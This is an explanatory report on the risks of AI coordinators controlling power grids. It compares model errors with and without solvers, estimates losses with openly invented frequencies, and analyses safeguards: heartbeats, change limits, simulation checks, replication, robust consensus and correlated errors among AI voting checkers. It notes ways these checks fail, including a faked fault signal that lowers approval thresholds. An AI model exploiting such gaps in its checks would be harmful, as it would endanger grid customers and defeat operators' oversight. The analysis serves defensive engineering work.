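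Wrong commands were more common when a language model had to do the calculations itself. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a test in which models scheduled electric car charging at a site with a 50-kilowatt limit. Without a solver (a program that computes the best schedule), GPT-4o's plans peaked at 76.9 kilowatts on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans peaked at only 28 kilowatts but fully charged just 28 percent of the cars, compared with 71 percent for the solver. When the models could call the solver, both reproduced its schedule on all 20 test days.

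The same work tested GPT-4o's repairs in 13 situations, nearly all of them faults, on each of three grids. The model had one attempt at each, without a simulator to check its idea first. It cleared every violation in 3 of the 13 situations on the 30-bus grid and in none on the 14-bus and 57-bus grids. A failed repair isn't always harmful, since it may leave the grid as it was. Newer models still made large errors without a solver. GPT-5.5's estimates of line flows on the 118-bus grid were wrong by 99 megawatts on average, and the error almost vanished when the model could run a power flow program.

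A solver doesn't help if it gets wrong inputs, such as false measurements. It also can't make an agent act. The charging test gave the models a clear task with a computable answer. The search for dangerous outages was closer to a coordinator's job because the models had to decide what to do next.

### An estimate of the annual loss

None of these tests measured how often a coordinator in service would go silent or issue a harmful command, so the estimate below uses invented frequencies. With losses taken from the three-line example, it can still show which quantities matter.

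| Quantity | Symbol | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour silences | $n_s$ | 10 a year |
| Commands that would cause a blackout | $n_w$ | 1 in ten years |
| Chance of a disturbance during a silence | $q$ | 0.00114 |
| Loss if a disturbance hits during a silence | $L_s$ | 120 MW |
| Loss from a harmful command | $L_w$ | 160 MW |
| Share of harmful commands stopped in time | $s$ | Unknown |

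The expected losses per year are

$$D_s = n_s\,q\,L_s = 10 \times 0.00114 \times 120 \approx 1.4 \text{ MW}$$

from silence and

$$D_w = n_w\,(1-s)\,L_w = 16\,(1-s) \text{ MW}$$

from harmful commands. The two are equal when

$$s = 1 - \frac{n_s\,q\,L_s}{n_w\,L_w} \approx 0.91.$$

People or software would therefore have to stop about 91 percent of harmful commands before silence became the larger problem, even though silences are 100 times as frequent.

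The result depends heavily on the inputs. In the table below, each row changes one of them.

| Change | Loss from silence, MW a year | Loss from harmful commands if none are stopped, MW a year | Share to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 16 | 91% |
| One harmful command a year | 1.4 | 160 | 99% |
| One harmful command a century | 1.4 | 1.6 | 14% |
| One silence a year falls in a storm with $q = 0.5$ | 61 | 16 | 0% |
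| $q = 0.07$ in every silence | 84 | 16 | 0% |

The last row uses the simulations in which the controller did nothing. If a grid lasts 5.5 days on average and is equally likely to collapse at any moment, the chance of a collapse within ten hours is about 7 percent, or about 60 times the chance of a line fault in the three-line example. Test grids are probably harder to run than most real ones, because an easy grid would give a controller nothing to do. But operators have the most reason to install a coordinator on grids that often need correction, and a silent coordinator also does the most damage there.

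The estimate is in megawatts, so it doesn't reflect how long people go without power. It also treats harmful commands as random, so it leaves out attackers who time them deliberately.

Nobody knows how large $s$ would be in practice. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a simulation check that let through 5.6 percent of unsafe commands when the demand data were off by up to 20 percent, and 30 percent when the real line limits were 20 percent lower than those in the model. With these shares, harmful commands would cause losses of 0.9 and 4.8 megawatts a year respectively, compared with 1.4 from silence.

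NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026 after more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load dropped off the grid within seconds. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that such losses can unfold faster than human operators can respond. Those data centres disconnected themselves, but a coordinator that controlled them could cause the same loss with one command.

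### Wider reach and shared errors

Suppose one coordinator runs ten areas like the one in the example, with the same number of silences and harmful commands as before. If each failure affects all ten areas, the expected losses rise tenfold, to 14 megawatts a year from silence and 160 from harmful commands. Stopping 91 percent of the harmful commands would still reduce their expected losses to about the same level as those from silence.

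The size of the worst event changes much more. If line faults are independent, two areas would black out during the same silence about once in 1,700 years. A harmful command that reaches all ten areas cuts off 1,600 megawatts at once, slightly more than the data centre load Virginia's grid lost in 2024. This happens every ten years if nobody stops the command. If the shock then caused as much damage again in the rest of the grid, the share of harmful commands that must be stopped would rise to 96 percent.

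Giving each area its own coordinator makes such an event less likely, provided the coordinators make different mistakes. Suppose each of the ten coordinators issues a harmful command once in ten years, and a tenth of these errors occur in all ten at once because the coordinators run the same model. The grid then loses 1,600 megawatts once a century. The remaining errors cause nine separate losses of 160 megawatts every ten years. The expected annual loss is the same as with one coordinator, but most of it comes from smaller losses that operators can plan for.

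A learned controller that responds wrongly to some pattern of demand may also repeat the error whenever the pattern returns. If each error led to five blackouts before engineers found the cause, harmful commands would cause the loss of 80 megawatts a year, and 98 percent of them would have to be stopped.

Checks can share errors as well. Two independent checks that each stop 70 percent of harmful commands together stop 91 percent, which is just about enough in the original estimate. But if both rely on the same incorrect line limits, the second may catch nothing the first misses, and the expected loss from harmful commands would then be 4.8 megawatts a year instead of 1.4.

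## Which safeguards turn a wrong command into no command, and what do they cost?

The estimate for an AI coordinator depended on the unknown share of harmful commands that are stopped in time. Engineers have several ways to raise that share. Most of them block suspicious commands and leave the device without one, but they sometimes block correct commands too. Blocking a correct command does little harm on a quiet day but can cause a blackout in an emergency, when the correct command is also unusual.

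### What a heartbeat can and can't reveal

A device that expects a heartbeat every second can detect almost at once that its controller has gone silent. In 2011, two trains collided near Wenzhou, China, killing 40 people. According to *GEOSHIELD* (Cai and Phan, 2025), lightning had cut off the front train's communication, and a faulty control unit then authorised the train behind it to enter the occupied track. In the paper's simulation of the accident, a missing heartbeat reveals within 0.2 seconds that the front train has gone silent, and the control centre stops the other train short of the front train's last known position. An ordinary heartbeat wouldn't have revealed the fault in the control unit, because the unit was still running.

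GeoShield, the system that Cai and Phan designed, makes heartbeats carry evidence that a command is right:

1. Several computers calculate the same command, and each signs its result.
2. The next heartbeat carries the signatures. If up to $f$ computers may be faulty, it needs $f+1$ of them, so at least one comes from a correct computer.
3. If the signatures are missing, the receiver rejects the command and asks for a new one.
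4. If no valid command arrives in time, the receiver switches to a safe mode with reduced functions.

In another simulation, a train is travelling at 90 metres per second towards an obstacle 10 kilometres away when a compromised computer sends it a false message that the track is clear for 20 kilometres. The driver sees the obstacle from 3 kilometres away, but the emergency brake needs almost 3.4 kilometres to stop the train, so it hits the obstacle at about 30 metres per second. With GeoShield, the train detects the missing signatures in the next heartbeat, 0.9 seconds after the false message. It then receives a corrected limit and stops in time.

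The false command was in force for about a second, which is harmless for a train with kilometres left to brake. A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so it would have to wait for the signatures before acting. That wait would also delay every correct command.

### Limits on the size and speed of a change

In the three-line example, limiting each cut in the plant's output to 30 megawatts would have blocked the wrong cut of 40 and prevented the blackout. Two cuts of 30 in a row would still be allowed, so the plant also needs a limit on the total change within, say, an hour.

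The same limit can block the right command. If two of the three lines fail, the last one carries all 120 megawatts, and the controller has to raise local output by 70 to bring that down to 50. If the plant accepts changes of only 30 megawatts, the line would carry 90 until it trips. Limiting cuts but not increases would solve this, because higher output relieves the import lines. But in an area that exports power, higher output can overload the lines and the controller has to cut it to relieve them, so engineers have to set the limit for each area and revise it when the usual flows change.

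A limit also has to be connected to something that can stop the command, which Knight Capital's wasn't.

### Simulating a command before carrying it out

A simulation check calculates the flows that a command would cause and blocks the command if a line would exceed its limit. It would allow the 70-megawatt increase that a fixed limit blocks. But it needs correct grid data, and Rafy's check missed many more unsafe commands when its line limits were wrong. False measurements that distort the controller's commands will probably distort the simulation too.

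The harm from false alarms depends on when they happen. Suppose a coordinator sends a command every five minutes, and a check blocks 1 percent of correct commands at random. The area is then without control 1 percent of the time. With one line fault a year and a loss of 120 megawatts if nobody responds, false alarms cause an average loss of 1.2 megawatts a year. In the earlier estimate, unchecked harmful commands caused a loss of 16 megawatts a year, so the check prevents more loss than it causes if it stops more than 7.5 percent of them.

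False alarms probably aren't random, though. The coordinator sends the right response to a line fault only about once a year, and a check designed around ordinary operation could easily mistake it for an error. If the check blocks a share $b$ of these responses and nobody corrects this in time, it costs $120b$ megawatts a year. Even a check that caught every harmful command would do more harm than good if

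$$120\,b > 16, \quad\text{or}\quad b > 13\text{ percent}.$$

These figures use the same invented frequencies as before, but they suggest that engineers should test a check mainly on emergencies, because a check with a low overall rate of false alarms could still have a high rate in emergencies.

### Local protection and a tested fallback

Relays and safety valves react to what a command does to the equipment, so they can work without detecting that the command was wrong. They protect the equipment but not necessarily the customers. In the three-line example, the relays protect the overloaded lines by disconnecting them, and the area loses 160 megawatts.

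A local controller that can override the command does better. If the plant measured the flow on the import lines and stopped reducing its output when that flow reached 50 megawatts, the wrong cut of 40 megawatts would become a harmless cut of 30. The pressure loop in the simulated chemical reactor was a similar override, but it worked only while its own reading was correct. Each override also adds a device that can act wrongly, as relays sometimes do.

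Once a safeguard has blocked a command, the damage depends on the device's fallback behaviour. In the Italian grid simulations, holding the last setting usually served more demand than disconnecting. Engineers have to test the fallback in advance and make it hard for anyone to trigger on purpose.

Cai and Phan simulated a system of two regions in which a compromised computer drops messages to force the other region into safe mode. Without a countermeasure, the system had an 11 percent chance of running for 30 days without entering safe mode. The countermeasure, GeoShield, keeps a score for each computer, which falls when messages are late and recovers when they are on time. When a computer's score reaches zero, GeoShield takes it off work between regions. With well-chosen settings, this raised the chance of staying in normal operation for 30 days to about 99.9 percent.

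Very strict settings did worse than moderate ones because they removed healthy computers after ordinary network delays, and the compromised computer sometimes got their work. In a test with two simulated substations, a compromised computer that avoided detection could still delay one message in 66.

### How many copies does it take?

Replication keeps a system working when some of its controllers fail. If failed controllers only go silent, surviving $f$ failures takes $f+1$ copies, because at least one copy still works and its answer is correct.

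If failed controllers can lie, the others have to outvote them. A device that receives every answer on time needs $2f+1$ copies, so that the correct ones are a majority. If messages can be late by any amount, it needs even more. Out of $n$ copies, the device can't wait for more than $n-f$ answers, since the other $f$ may have crashed. But those $f$ may also be correct and merely slow, in which case all $f$ liars are among the answers it has. The correct answers are then in the majority only if

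$$(n-f)-f > f, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge 3f+1.$$

| What the system has to handle | Copies needed | $f=1$ | $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | $f+1$ | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong output, all messages on time | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong output, messages late by any amount | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |

With three copies of a controller and late messages, a device might receive a command for 80 megawatts from one copy, a command for 40 from another and nothing from the last. It can't tell which command is right, and waiting may not help. Adding a fourth copy guarantees that a third command arrives, and at least two of the three are correct.

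GeoShield needs $2f+1$ computers in each region but runs each task on only $f+1$ of them. That is too few to outvote $f$ faulty computers, but at least one copy is correct, so any wrong result produces a mismatch. Other computers then repeat the calculation to identify which result was wrong. The saving depends on the physical process tolerating a brief error. For automatic load shedding, for example, Cai and Phan give a limit of 2 seconds. Zyzzyva, an established protocol that uses $3f+1$ copies, needed 1.4 to 2.9 times as much computing time as GeoShield under ideal conditions, and 4.2 to 6.4 times as much when messages were missing.

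Two of GeoShield's assumptions are a problem for AI. It assumes correct sensors, so it doesn't protect against false measurements. It also assumes that correct copies always produce identical results, whereas language models usually include some randomness. Two healthy copies of a model could therefore produce different results and flag each other as faulty. Removing the randomness would fix that, but then all copies would make the same mistakes, and the wrong commands would carry valid signatures.

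### Agreement by discarding extreme values

Controllers can also coordinate without a central controller. Each one repeatedly moves its value towards the average of its neighbours' values until all agree. *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) notes that one controller can lead all the others to a value of its choice by never changing its own. A crashed controller has a similar effect if its neighbours keep reading its last value, so holding the last setting is a poor fallback here.

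LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple defence. If up to $F$ neighbours may be bad, each controller updates its value in three steps, which *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) also sets out:

1. Sort the values received from the neighbours.
2. Discard the $F$ largest of those above its own value and the $F$ smallest of those below it. If there are fewer than $F$ on one side, discard them all.
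3. Average the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a controller has the value 80, its neighbours report 78, 79, 82, 83 and 300, and $F=1$. A plain average would be 117. The rule discards 78 and 300 and averages the rest, which gives 81. In a suitable network, the correct controllers eventually agree on a value within the range they started from, whatever the faulty ones send.

The discarded 78 was correct, so the final value is usually not the true average. This matters little when all correct values should be similar, as with the grid's frequency. But when only one controller is close enough to a fault to measure it, its neighbours will discard the only reading that shows the fault.

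The rule also needs many links. With $F$ bad nodes, no method can guarantee agreement if removing $2F$ nodes can split the network. A connectivity of $2F+1$ is enough for some methods, but LeBlanc and colleagues showed that it isn't enough for controllers that have information only about their own neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives an example of such a failure. A version with 20 controllers has two groups of ten, with each controller linked to everyone in its own group and to a different partner in the other. Splitting this network requires removing at least ten controllers. But if one group starts at 50 and the other at 100, each controller receives only one value that differs from its own and discards it, so the groups never agree even though no controller has failed.

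The network needs $r$-robustness, which means that for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. The network of 20 is only 1-robust. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) states that $(2F+1)$-robustness is enough when each correct node has at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours. The maximum robustness of a network of $n$ nodes is $n/2$, rounded up. Ten controllers can therefore reach 5-robustness, which is enough when each correct controller has at most two Byzantine neighbours.

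If bad controllers must send the same false value to everyone, ten well-linked controllers can tolerate four of them. Letting bad controllers send different false values to different neighbours thus halves the number this guarantee covers. It also raises the minimum number of neighbours each controller needs from $2F$ to $2F+1$, according to *Event-triggered Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022). Lee and Panagou designed networks that reach maximum robustness with as few links as possible, which is useful because checking the robustness of a large existing network can take impractically long.

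### When the copies make the same mistake

All these counts assume that at most $f$ copies are wrong at once, which is reasonable for broken hardware but much less so for AI models. If three controllers each err 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, as with the relays. But three copies of one model may make the same mistakes, and then voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

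Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions, a job similar to that of a coordinator's checker. In their statistical analysis, the correlation $\rho$ measures how much of each language model's judgement comes from a factor that all of them share. Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three was almost no better than a single vote. Openly available models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6.

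Their model also gives the error rate of a majority vote with an unlimited number of models:

$$\varepsilon = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of one model and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the model to controllers that err 1 percent of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Majority of three wrong | Unlimited majority wrong |
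|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0.6 (different families) | 0.42% | 0.13% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 1% | 1% |

If the models' errors are independent, a vote among three models stops 97 percent of wrong commands, more than the 91 percent needed under the earlier estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the vote stops only 58 percent, and even an unlimited number of models would stop only 87 percent. Li and Hai's models made their errors on ordinary test questions, so the correlation may differ for rare errors in grid control.

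It may well be higher, because models seem to share some failures that pairwise correlations don't capture. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a calculation from pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1 percent. Voting can't produce the right answer to a problem that every model gets wrong. The 5.2 percent figure is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent, and a few of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key.

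If two models propose different wrong commands, no command has a majority and the device can hold its setting. But wrong models often agree, which removes this warning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

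Choosing models that differ from each other helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text. The most diverse pairs shared about half as many wrong answers beyond what chance would explain as the least diverse pairs did. Giving copies of one model different instructions seems less promising. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this in competition mathematics and concluded that it doesn't work. By its formula, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. A conventional solver or a relay with its own sensor probably adds more protection than another language model, because it has less in common with the controller.

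### How many votes should a command need?

A stricter voting rule stops more harmful commands but also blocks more correct ones. Li and Hai illustrate this with five checkers that each approve 80 percent of good proposals and 25 percent of bad ones. The results below assume that the checkers' errors are independent.

| Approvals required | Correct commands blocked | Harmful commands approved |
|---|---|---|
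| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.1% |

If the five always vote alike, unanimous approval is no more reassuring than a single vote. Whatever the voting rule, they would then block 20 percent of correct commands and approve 25 percent of harmful ones.

The best voting rule depends on how much harm each type of error does. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the rule on that basis and accounting for shared errors reduced losses by 16 percent compared with always using a majority. For a grid, this suggests that a command should need more approvals on a quiet day than after a line fault, when blocking a correct command can cause a blackout. The system would then need a reliable signal that a fault has occurred, or an attacker could fake one to reduce the number of approvals required.

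### What the official guidance recommends

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) is voluntary guidance on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published it jointly on December 3, 2025. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems, and it advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop.

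Several recommendations in the guidance correspond to the safeguards above. Operators should set safe operating bounds for devices, compare AI output with readings from other sensors, and test a system away from live equipment first. They should also decide in advance when to switch from AI to conventional automation or manual control, and their emergency plans should include the steps for bypassing the AI. Preferably, they should send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network, so that it doesn't become a route into that network.

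CISA and its partners also recognise that false alarms from safeguards can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators. They want operators to know how many false alarms occur for each real fault. In the earlier example, with one command every five minutes and 1 percent of correct commands blocked, there would be about 10,500 false alarms for each harmful command. The guidance leaves the choice of thresholds to operators.

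The guidance warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that problems with an AI in direct control can escalate before anyone notices. Keeping people involved in decisions helps with both, but human approval takes time. In the three-line example, if an operator approves the right command too late after a line fault, the area loses as much power as it would with a silent controller.
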